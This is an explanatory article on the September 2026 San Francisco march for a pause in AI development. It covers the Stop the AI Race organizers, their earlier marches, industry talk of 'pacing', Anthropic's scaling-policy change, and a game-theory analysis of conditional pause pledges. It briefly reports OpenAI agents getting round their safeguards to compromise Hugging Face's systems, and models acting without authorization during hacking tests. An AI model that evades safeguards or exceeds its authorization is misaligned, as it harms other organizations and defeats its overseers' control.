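# The September 2026 San Francisco march for a pause in AI development

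## The march of September 17, 2026, and the two weeks before it

The San Francisco march for a pause in AI development was a small street protest on Thursday, September 17, 2026. The campaign group Stop the AI Race planned a route from the headquarters of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, to the offices of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and on to City Hall. The marchers wanted a pause on more powerful AI models. They also wanted the mayor and the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, to declare an "AI emergency" and enforce a pause inside San Francisco. Five days earlier, the heads of the leading AI companies had called for slower development, but none had called for a stop.

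The group planned to rally at 9 a.m. outside OpenAI, in the Mission Bay district, set off at 10 and reach Anthropic, at 500 Howard Street, by 10:45. At 11 the marchers would leave for City Hall, where a last rally would start at 11:30 and end by noon. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) described walking the first leg, from Mission Bay to Anthropic's building beside the Transbay Transit Center, with the same group on a Saturday in July. The July march had targeted only companies, and the group added City Hall in September along with a new demand.

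The march fell on the last day of Dreamforce, the conference that the business-software company Salesforce held in San Francisco from September 15 to 17. Barmann (2026) had pointed out the overlap two days earlier in *Tuesday Morning Topline*, a column on the local news site SFist. On the evening of the march, Kafton (2026) reported for the television station KTVU, in *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on*, that AI was the main topic on the minds of attendees, speakers and hosts.

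In KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, Torrez (2026) reported that about two dozen people gathered that morning. In the 6:22 a.m. version, published more than two and a half hours before the first rally was due, Torrez wrote that protesters were gathering but gave no number. An edit at 2:52 p.m. included the figure, so it appears to be an observation rather than the organizers' forecast. The headline's "outside Dreamforce" dates from the early version, so it is weaker evidence of where people stood. Reports of "dozens" of marchers don't contradict Torrez, although the word tends to suggest more than twenty-four.

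The turnout of two dozen is a poor gauge of how many people share the marchers' worry, because the march was held on a working day at a few days' notice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cited a poll from the same week in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Among both Trump and Harris voters, 17% thought it almost certain. In another poll, 60% of the electorate believed that AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Answering a pollster takes less commitment than marching on a Thursday morning, and people can fear AI without wanting a city government to halt it, but the polls still suggest that the worry is far more common than the turnout would indicate.

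### Frontier, pause and pacing

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general ability reached so far, and a frontier company is one that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *More than 1200 AI experts call for framework to manage pace* defines frontier models in nearly the same way, as "the most capable models under development today". A model at the frontier one year can be well behind it the next. In mid-September 2026, the frontier included GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI had released, and whatever models the companies were training privately.

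In this dispute, a pause means halting the development of more powerful frontier models while existing ones stay in use. It would take effect at training, the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities from data. Nine days before the march, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to the Fortune article *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). A pause would have stopped work on the new model but left Astra on the market, with no change for its users.

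The milder word, "pacing", gained currency in late July 2026 with "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from employees of the leading AI companies to the US government. It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more than 1,300 by September, according to Nolan. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". These tools would be available in case the technology advanced too fast for the people building it, but, as The Next Web stressed, the signers did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

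By September Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were using "pacing" more definitely, to mean slowing frontier development without stopping it. The organizers of the march then stretched the word further. In their call to march, they asked the city for a pause in one place and a "full pacing" of frontier development in another, as though the two were the same. This may have been partly tactical, since it let the marchers present their demand as the companies' own request taken seriously. But the two differ in practice, since a company that takes eighteen months over its next model instead of nine has slowed its work without pausing it.

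In July, the heads of the American AI companies were coming to believe that a slowdown might soon be necessary and that none of them could risk slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, defecting means continuing to train models. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses its position, and the frontier advances anyway.

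Campaigners therefore ask for a conditional pause, a pledge to pause if every other major developer credibly does the same. A chief executive can make that pledge without falling behind rivals, because it takes effect only when they stop too. Stop the AI Race made it the one demand of the July march. Sloan, who would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, joined because of the request's "elegance". The September demand, an emergency order from one city, would instead bind companies in San Francisco whether or not anyone elsewhere had agreed to stop.

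Recursive self-improvement means AI systems developing better versions of themselves with little human help. If a model can design and test most of its successor, and the successor is better at research, it can produce the next model sooner. If this continues, people may not have time to examine one model before the next arrives, and any flaw they miss can pass to later models. AI already does part of this work. In the week of the march, Anthropic said that AI "leads" more than a quarter of its research and development, as Hashim and colleagues reported. That is progress toward a system that improves itself unaided, but still some way short of one.

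Nolan wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic also expect stronger models to help work out how to make later models safe, which gives them a safety argument for continuing development. Pachocki argued in a September 6 blog post that more powerful AI was needed to make future AI safe, but that racing towards recursive self-improvement was risky. He favored voluntary steps by the companies to slow down, and binding rules that might hold all of them to a more measured pace.

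### From the lawmakers' letter to the march

Two days before that post, on September 4, state legislators had asked the companies for something similar. The three main signers were Scott Wiener, a California state senator from San Francisco, Alex Bores of the New York Assembly and Daniel Didech of the Illinois House. All three had written AI safety laws. Wiener's Senate Bill 53 came first, in 2025, followed later that year by Bores's RAISE Act in New York. Didech's Senate Bill 315, passed in Illinois in 2026, was the first law in the country to require third-party safety auditors. Two more state senators, Andrew Gounardes of New York and Mary Edly-Allen of Illinois, also signed.

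They proposed a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework, or MAP Framework. According to the press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the leading companies would jointly negotiate the terms. They would then pace the development of increasingly powerful models until safety research caught up, and independent third parties would verify compliance. Verification lets each party to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. This addresses the prisoner's dilemma because a company has less reason to cheat if it would be caught, and less reason to suspect its rivals. Because the end point is not a date, somebody would have to judge when safety research had caught up.

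The lawmakers sought a private agreement so that the companies would act at once instead of racing on while governments caught up. They stressed that the pact would not replace state, federal or international action. They had two recent events in mind. The first was the news that OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had got round their safeguards and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The lawmakers called the agents' behavior "a warning shot to us all". The second was the unveiling of Astra, the first OpenAI model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company classes as "critical".

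On Monday, September 7, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a long post on social media. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that AI companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human.) In his view, OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

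Researchers had quit AI companies with warnings before, but Nolan noted that most of the earlier criticism was directed at OpenAI, while Anthropic, which presents itself as the company most concerned with safety, had largely escaped it. The replies were even more unusual, because two current Anthropic employees, both in charge of safety research, publicly agreed with parts of what Coxon had written.

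Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. He wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He wrote that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that researchers so far had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

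These statements carry weight as testimony about the companies, although they added no new technical evidence. Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgment that nobody can check the way one checks a measurement. Coxon had left and could criticize freely, but Hubinger and Marks were describing the company where they had careers, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan reported that the sale could come as soon as mid-October and might value the company at close to $2 trillion. OpenAI reportedly wanted more than $1 trillion for its own offering. Those sums give some idea of the commercial pressure Marks had in mind.

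OpenAI and Anthropic had shown on a small scale that they could stop, by taking steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models had acted without authorization during tests of hacking ability. These measures were temporary, and both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time. Coxon wanted the companies' researchers to press for more, and urged them to use the moment to call for different conditions rather than put their heads down because "it's happening anyway". Ten days later, Stop the AI Race also appealed to AI company employees, inviting them to join the march and back its demand on the city.

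On Saturday, September 12, Amodei endorsed slowing the race, and the heads of the other leading companies made similar statements. They also wanted Congress to pass legislation urgently. On September 14, OpenAI put off its share offering and President Donald Trump dismissed the fears about AI. Hashim and colleagues quoted him complaining that week of "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers".

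By the morning of September 15 the march was in the local news. Barmann reported it alongside Amodei's change of tone and OpenAI's postponement. The organizers gave a narrower reason for marching that week, which did not mention Coxon or the state lawmakers. Amodei and Altman had asked for government intervention in the pace of frontier development, they argued, and the US government had not yet answered, so they would take the request to the local authorities. Trump's remarks were arguably an answer, but they gave the marchers little reason to appeal to Washington again.

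## The organizers and their earlier protests

Michaël Trazzi, the founder and main organizer of Stop the AI Race, is a former AI safety researcher from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. By September 2025, when he was 29, he had moved into media. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* (2025), he wrote that he had started a YouTube channel, produced a podcast on AI safety, and made short films and a documentary on American AI policy. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that he has also been a fellow at The Frame, an eight-week program for people who make videos about AI safety. This training is useful to him because his protests have been small and have depended heavily on press coverage.

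What worried Trazzi most was recursive self-improvement, which he thought could spiral far beyond human control.

### The 2025 hunger strikes

On September 1, 2025, another activist, Guido Reichstadter, sat down in a folding chair outside Anthropic's building on Howard Street and began a hunger strike. He took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) and called on everyone at the company to "immediately stop their reckless actions". Days later Trazzi began his own fast outside Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. He wrote in *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind* that he was there to support Reichstadter.

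The two men wanted slightly different things. Reichstadter had founded Stop AI, which seeks a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence, and he wanted Anthropic to stop at once, whatever its rivals did. According to The Hans India's *Activists Launch Hunger Strike Against AI Development*, he had fasted for 15 days over the climate in 2022 and was awaiting trial for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's headquarters.

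Trazzi's first statement was nearly as sweeping, but he soon made a much narrower request. Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) reports that his "only ask" was for Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, to say that he would release no more frontier models if the other frontier companies also stopped. If enough leaders said so in public, Trazzi argued, "you get global coordination around a pause". This was an early version of the conditional pause he would demand in 2026, but it covered only the release of models, so a company could have kept the promise while training stronger models in private.

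Neither company responded immediately to Business Insider. Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, according to Futurism. Trazzi later made a 22-minute documentary about the protest. In *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he gave his own assessment of the protest, pointing to coverage in The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News, and to support from DeepMind employees.

In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Hassabis said he would be open to a conditional pause. This had been the main request of the DeepMind protest, as Stop The AI Race noted, but it doesn't follow that the protest changed his mind. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). The group kept asking for formal commitments partly because one executive's remark does not bind the next.

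### Other organizers and money

Little is on record about who else runs Stop the AI Race. Press reports of the marches mostly name Trazzi. Ronak Mehta appears to have helped with the July march, since *You Should Come to The AI Protest* (Mehta, 2026) says "we'll have a full overtime SFPD [San Francisco Police Department] escort".

The group's funding is just as unclear. Manifund, a site where donors support projects, lists a documentary by Trazzi about California's part in the debate over AI, but that doesn't show who funds the marches. After the July march, which featured a marching band, Sloan wondered in print who had paid for it. PauseAI US, an older and more formal organization, had three staff and a projected annual budget of $440,000, according to *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. That is tiny compared with the companies it campaigns against, and nothing suggests that Stop the AI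 Race is larger than PauseAI US.

### The marches of March and July 2026

The group held its first march on Saturday, March 21, 2026. The marchers planned to rally at Anthropic at noon, walk south to OpenAI and west to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and finish with a celebration in Dolores Park. Trazzi (2026) explained in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* that the march was timed to follow Anthropic's removal of a commitment to pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules.

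Trazzi's announced speakers included Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable, and Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of PauseAI, also spoke. Trazzi told the local television station KGO that once everyone had agreed to a conditional pause, "I think we can enforce this pausing of AI" (Campbell, 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Transformer described the marchers as mostly men, nearly all white and very earnest. One carried a sign about the chips used to train AI that read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER".

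The organizers announced the second march for June 27, on the same route as in March, and then moved it to Saturday, July 11. This time it started at OpenAI, went on to Anthropic and ended at Google DeepMind's San Francisco offices, leaving out xAI. They called it "The AI Protest" and said that 13 groups were taking part. Soares, Krueger and Fithian were due to speak again, and Trazzi hoped to add speakers from other parts of the coalition. *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) includes a photograph of marchers crossing the Fourth Street bridge behind a "STOP THE AI RACE" banner. Other banners read "PAUSE AI" and "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE".

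| March | Expected beforehand | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 | about 140 (Trazzi) | "dozens" (Campbell); between a few dozen and a couple of hundred (Transformer); nearly 200 (Futurism) |
| July 11 | about 200 (Trazzi) | "hundreds" (Hunter); "low hundreds" (Sloan) |
| September 17 | no figure | about two dozen (Torrez) |

Most of these reports are consistent with a crowd of between 100 and 200 in March, if "dozens" is read loosely. Estimates for July range from over 100 to about 400. Hunter and Sloan were both there, so their accounts deserve more weight than any forecast, and Sloan's "low hundreds" is probably the best description. The July march was therefore likely larger, but perhaps not by much.

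Trazzi called the March protest the biggest AI safety protest in US history. There had been few such protests, and the description excludes marches abroad and protests about other issues. Organizers of a London march in late February had claimed up to 500 people, and 200 had protested against data centers in Virginia that month, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*.

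### Allies with different aims

PauseAI is Stop the AI Race's closest ally. It campaigns for an international treaty, uses nonviolent methods and trains volunteers to lobby politicians, as *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes. But it is warier of the AI companies. Felix de Simone, an organizer at PauseAI US who came from environmental policy, said that climate campaigning had taught him "we shouldn't trust industry", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. A campaign for public pledges from chief executives requires some trust in them or a way to hold them to their pledges.

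MIRI did research before it turned to street protest, and for decades its leading figures treated persuading the general public as a distraction. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky have since written a popular book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices. Krueger shares their fear of extinction but has been more interested in building what he called a "broad anti-AI coalition".

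He said this at an early March protest by QuitGPT, a campaign to get people to quit ChatGPT. About three dozen people had gathered outside OpenAI after it replaced Anthropic as the Pentagon's main AI supplier. Platformer's reporter found them worried about surveillance, autonomous weapons, data centers and billionaires. Most of those interviewed used AI regularly, and several were loyal users of Anthropic's Claude. The reporter left wondering "whether there was really a coalition here at all". Less than three weeks later, QuitGPT members joined a march whose first stop was Anthropic.

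Stop AI differs more in both aims and methods. It wants to shut OpenAI down, and advertised a July 2025 protest under the slogan "Close OpenAI!", according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*. Elmore, apparently referring to Stop AI, wrote that she had expelled the founders of a rival group from PauseAI because they wanted "to do illegal things and disruptive stunts". Even so, Reichstadter took part in the March protest where Elmore spoke, so both could evidently support its single demand.

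Other allies came from outside the AI safety world, including the National Union of Healthcare Workers and groups concerned mainly with jobs, housing or data centers. Mehta said those coming in July included nurses, artists and climate advocates. Humans First, which had representatives at the March protest, describes its goal as an "America First AI policy". According to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026), the group planned a national day of protest against data centers a week after the July march. Axios called Humans First conservative, though the group also employs Alex McCoy as head of "Left Coalition".

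In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*, the blogger Scott Alexander described the July marchers as about half AI safety people and half "random anti-data-center-type groups". He wrote this before the march to guide readers who were thinking of going, so it is not a count of who came.

### One narrow demand or a wider movement

At the July march, a mixed crowd united behind one narrow demand. This was a compromise in a debate that people concerned with AI safety had been having since at least 2025. Some feared that a popular movement would lose its focus on catastrophic risk, while others thought the cause would make no progress without such a movement.

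The commentator Anton Leicht set out the first view at length in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. The essay argues that the central difficulty is that people join movements for specific requests, while useful AI policy keeps changing with the technology. If campaigners had organized around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, their demand would now be unworkable. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits and keep their supporters because everyone can count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht expected an AI safety movement to drift toward more popular causes, such as jobs, the environment or dislike of big technology companies.

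Leicht also thought campaigners could undermine the support they already had. In 2025, 99 senators voted down a federal moratorium on state AI laws, he argued, because they believed the public opposition was genuine. If funders visibly built a movement, opponents could dismiss real worry as manufactured. Experts working quietly on policy would suffer too, since the public might judge them by the movement's worst moments.

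This last fear became more concrete in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Contrary to Leicht, Transformer argued that political organizing gives angry people something better to do. One case is not enough to settle the question, and posting in an open chat group is a weak link to an organization.

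Leicht argued against a mass movement of any kind and preferred small organizations with a definite constituency, such as the youth group Encode. Still, much of what he wrote supports keeping the demand narrow. One of his objections doesn't apply to the conditional pause, because it names no level of ability for the next model to surpass. The drift he feared was visible by spring 2026, when Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released an AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* noted that the populist turn was not working out quite as safety advocates had hoped. A halt to new data centers would make AI development harder, but companies could keep training stronger models in existing ones.

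Supporters of a wider coalition reply that a narrow movement is too weak to win anything. Transformer argued that hedged demands such as the conditional pause "can only rally so many people". McCoy predicted that the protests that mattered would be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He called these "symptoms" and saw the underlying problem as a small group of investors and executives gathering enormous power unchecked. If he is right, a nurse worried about her job and a researcher worried about extinction are both objecting to that concentration of power.

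The industry's money strengthens this case. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, had reported raising more than $75 million by April. McCoy argued that safety advocates cannot match that without allies who have power of their own. Polling from 2025 also supports the case, because extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group and so might reach lawmakers only as part of a longer list. Polls from the week of the march suggest that worry about extinction was widespread by September 2026, but people can have that worry and still care more about everyday problems such as rent.

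Mehta responded by seeking a wider crowd without changing the demand. People could come because of data centers' water use or harm to children, but the march would ask for a conditional pause because of mass unemployment, concentrated power and catastrophe. Mehta also wanted AI company employees there because they, unlike nurses and artists, could say that they were building the technology and still wanted it to slow down. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, had made a similar case at the London march in February. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reports that he told a crowd with "different concerns" that they had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

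The July turnout gives this approach some support. McCoy had said that talk of extinction among rich technologists would not bring hundreds of people to a protest. Hundreds did come, but perhaps half belonged to groups with other priorities, so both sides could cite the turnout as evidence for their view. Any growth since March can't be credited to the coalition alone, because the organizers also had more time to prepare and a first march to build on.

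### The change in September

Both earlier marches took place on Saturday afternoons and asked only for pledges from chief executives. The September march, on a Thursday morning, was the first to also target a government. Trazzi called it a "rapid-response" protest and announced it less than two days ahead, whereas the July march had been public for weeks. His March notice had come almost as late as the September one, but by then he was expecting about 140 people. In September he gave no expected turnout and named no speakers or allied groups.

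The group was appealing to AI company employees, who were more likely to be in their offices on a Thursday than on a Saturday. But a weekday was a bad time to march for most other people with jobs, which, along with the short notice, probably explains much of the fall in turnout since July. The new demand may also have put off some people who had marched in July for the conditional pause.

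## The demand for a pause that binds every company

Before September 2026, Stop the AI Race demanded only that each chief executive of a major AI company publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major developer in the world credibly does the same. In its first notice for the March march, Stop The AI Race (2026) called this a "pause in principle" and wanted "independent auditors ensuring compliance". In its final March notice, the group dropped both the auditors and the word "credibly", without which a rival's bare promise might be enough to trigger the pause. The word was back by July, when Sloan copied out the demand.

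A chief executive who made the commitment would not have to change anything right away. The company could keep training stronger models until every other major developer was ready to stop. Developers everywhere would then stop training more powerful models, while people kept using the existing ones. Sloan thought the world could easily live with that. Sloan credits Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, with the point that even if development stopped at once, businesses and researchers could spend decades absorbing the models they already have.

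The organizers don't list the "major" developers or say how much better a model must be to count as more powerful. It is unclear whether a company would break the commitment by training an existing model further during a pause, or by looking for cheaper training methods to use afterward. Nobody has the job of deciding whether a rival has credibly stopped.

The largest gap in the marchers' demand is that it doesn't say how a pause would end. In March, SFist complained that the group was not explicit about what it wanted people to accomplish during one. Marina Favaro and Clark wrote in Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that a credible pause has to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", and the marchers specify only the trigger.

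Other proposals go further. Under the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*, a developer whose model failed tests for dangerous abilities would stop related work, other developers would hear of it and stop too, and all of them would take precautions before resuming. PauseAI would allow models to be released only after tests found no dangerous capabilities, and would never allow superintelligent systems to be trained if aligning them proved impossible. By contrast, *What happens after we stop AI* argues for deciding what to do next only after the stop, since everyone should have a say and most people would first need time to learn about AI.

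Under the demand, each company would pause on condition that all the others did. Any major developer could therefore end the pause by resuming training, since the rest would then be free to resume as well. The marchers probably would not like that ending.

### The argument for committing now

The marchers' argument for a pause starts with the danger of AI. Trazzi told reporters in March that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself "could be a danger to the human race", and that the chief executives themselves called the risk real, Futurism reported. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes this, citing the project's own research against the claim that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system.

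But the marchers need only the weaker claim that people could lose control of AI. Favaro and Clark described how this might happen if the rare misbehavior of today's models compounds as models build their successors, and people understand it less and less. Pachocki wrote in September that no company had solved "alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Still, how much anyone should give up to avoid losing control depends on how likely and how near that is, not just on whether it is possible.

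The marchers and the executives both say that competition keeps worried companies from stopping on their own. When chief executives signed the July letter on pacing, Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop," according to The Next Web. Favaro and Clark conceded that a company could pause alone immediately. They argued that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause, because it would change which company was in front without giving the world a way to decide what to do next. So when executives say they can't stop, they mean that they would lose a lot by stopping and achieve little. This is a weaker excuse than being unable to stop, but it may well be true.

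A shared commitment is meant to remove that excuse. The usual objection is that China would not join. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies paced themselves, and SFist wrote that getting every Chinese company to agree "seems impossible". The marchers can reply that their condition covers Chinese companies, so an American company that signs would not have to pause if they refused. This is a good answer to the fear of falling behind, but it also means that a single refusal anywhere would keep the pledge from taking effect.

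Finally, the group argues that leaders should commit now. "Slowing down requires coordination, not unilateral action," it wrote in its first March notice, which asked Amodei to make coordination possible by publicly committing to stop if others did. A company might object that promising a pause makes little sense before anyone can check compliance. Supporters could answer that the promise requires almost nothing of the company in the meantime and gives governments a reason to build the checks. But a promise that requires so little is also easy to make insincerely.

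### What a pledge can do without enforcement

Simple arithmetic helps show when a pledge would work. Suppose two companies must each choose between pausing and racing without knowing what the other will do. The table gives the payoff, in arbitrary units, to the company choosing a row. The rival faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

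Each company does best if both pause and worst if it pauses alone. Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is the better choice only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which means that *p* must be above two-thirds.

A company that puts its rival's chance of pausing at 60% will race, since racing is worth 2.6 and pausing 2.4, even though it would prefer that both pause. If a public pledge raised its estimate to 80%, pausing would be worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. Once both had paused, neither would gain by breaking the agreement, because racing alone is worth 3 and staying paused is worth 4. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or assurance game. In such a game, a pledge can work without a penalty for breaking it, provided the companies believe it.

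A company's signature on a promise to pause is weak evidence that it intends to keep it. A company that secretly means to race also has a reason to sign, because its payoff is 3 instead of 2 if its rival pauses. The word "credibly" is therefore an important part of the demand.

The condition also gets harder to meet with more companies. Suppose that each of four rivals is 90% likely to pause, independently of the others, and that one defector is enough to spoil the pause. The chance that all four pause is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, just short of the two-thirds needed. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a less demanding condition for researchers, who would step away from work on AI capabilities for some months if "enough" of their peers at the frontier companies made the same pledge. Some people would go on working, however.

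If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing becomes worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* at any probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described in July. Trust doesn't solve it, because even a company certain that its rival will pause gets 5 by racing and only 4 by pausing.

Enforcement can make the agreement stable again. A penalty greater than 1 for racing alone would bring its payoff below 4. Detection could also work if a company caught training in secret ended up with 2 instead of 5 because its rival resumed. A chance of detection above one-third would then lower the expected payoff of cheating below 4.

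The danger partly determines which set of numbers is closer to the truth. An executive who thinks a company racing alone could lose control of its own AI will not value racing alone very highly. One who is confident in the company's safety work, or who mainly sees a chance at a near-monopoly, will value it more. Favaro and Clark called the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" because whoever carried on could inherit the lead, which suggests a value much closer to 5 than to 3. Companies may also disagree on the value, and one that puts it at 5 can ruin the pause for all the others.

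### What company leaders had said before September 2026

By early 2026 several leaders had said something close to what the marchers wanted, and the group's notices quoted them. At Davos in January, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he replied. He said he had long hoped that the best researchers would take the final steps together, in an international institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But he added that a pause was "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. AI safety advocates applauded his answer online. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces a less impressed response from the journalist Robert Wright, who called it "actually a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expected all the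 other companies to agree soon.

Amodei was less definite. In a joint session with Hassabis at Davos, he said he wished there were five to ten years before AI matched people at everything, instead of the one or two he thought possible. When the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, told him he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace. He said that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the race would be between him and Hassabis, which he was "very confident that we can work out", according to the World Economic Forum transcript.

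The organizers overstated Amodei's position. In their first March notice, they wrote that he had told the Davos audience he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause. In the joint session, he was talking about slowing down, and only if chip exports ended. He may have gone further elsewhere, since a bill that Sanders drafted in March quotes Amodei as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did too. The bill also quotes Elon Musk as saying in 2025 that he would "certainly slow down AI and robotics" if he could.

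The group also cited OpenAI's 2018 charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it did. OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This commitment differs from a pause because OpenAI would stop competing in order to help another project build AGI, and frontier development would continue. OpenAI did not mention stepping aside in the new principles it published in April 2026, as Euronews (2026) noted.

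Anthropic had made the strongest commitment to pause, but later retreated from it. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out levels of AI ability and the safeguards each required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. This pledge did not depend on what competitors did.

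On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the industry recommendations. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had previously promised to accept the 0 in the payoff table if necessary, but it dropped that promise in the new policy.

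Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post published the same day. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before they finished. The company also cited an "anti-regulatory political climate" and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. These are reasonable grounds for doubting that the old policy would have worked as intended, but less convincing grounds for dropping the promise to pause, since a company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous has more reason for caution.

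The organizers wrote that Anthropic "quietly dropped" its commitment, which is unfair because the company explained the change publicly. They also left out two promises that Anthropic kept. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match them, delaying development if necessary. Neither promise amounts to a conditional pause, because rivals could all stop training without triggering either one, and Anthropic judges whether the conditions apply.

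The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments could be trusted. This is awkward for the marchers as well as for Anthropic, because if a detailed written policy lasted less than two and a half years, a sentence from a chief executive might not last longer. The marchers' best reply is that the old promise was hard to keep because it could have left Anthropic pausing alone, whereas under a conditional pause it would stop only when its rivals did.

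Anthropic came close to that position in a June essay by Favaro and Clark. They wrote that if systems existed for checking that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Sloan thought this passage shared the spirit of the marchers' demand. Trazzi did not accept it, arguing on the group's website that saying a company "expects" to pause does not commit it to pausing.

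The distinction matters because an expectation is a forecast of one's own behavior, so a company that later acts differently hasn't broken a promise. That gives rivals less to rely on when deciding whether to stop, and employees and the public less to hold the company to. The essay also made the pause conditional on verification systems that nobody had built. But Favaro and Clark were more specific than the marchers about what a workable pause would need, and after February it's hard to be sure that "commit" would have bound the company much more tightly than "expect".

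### From asking executives to asking governments

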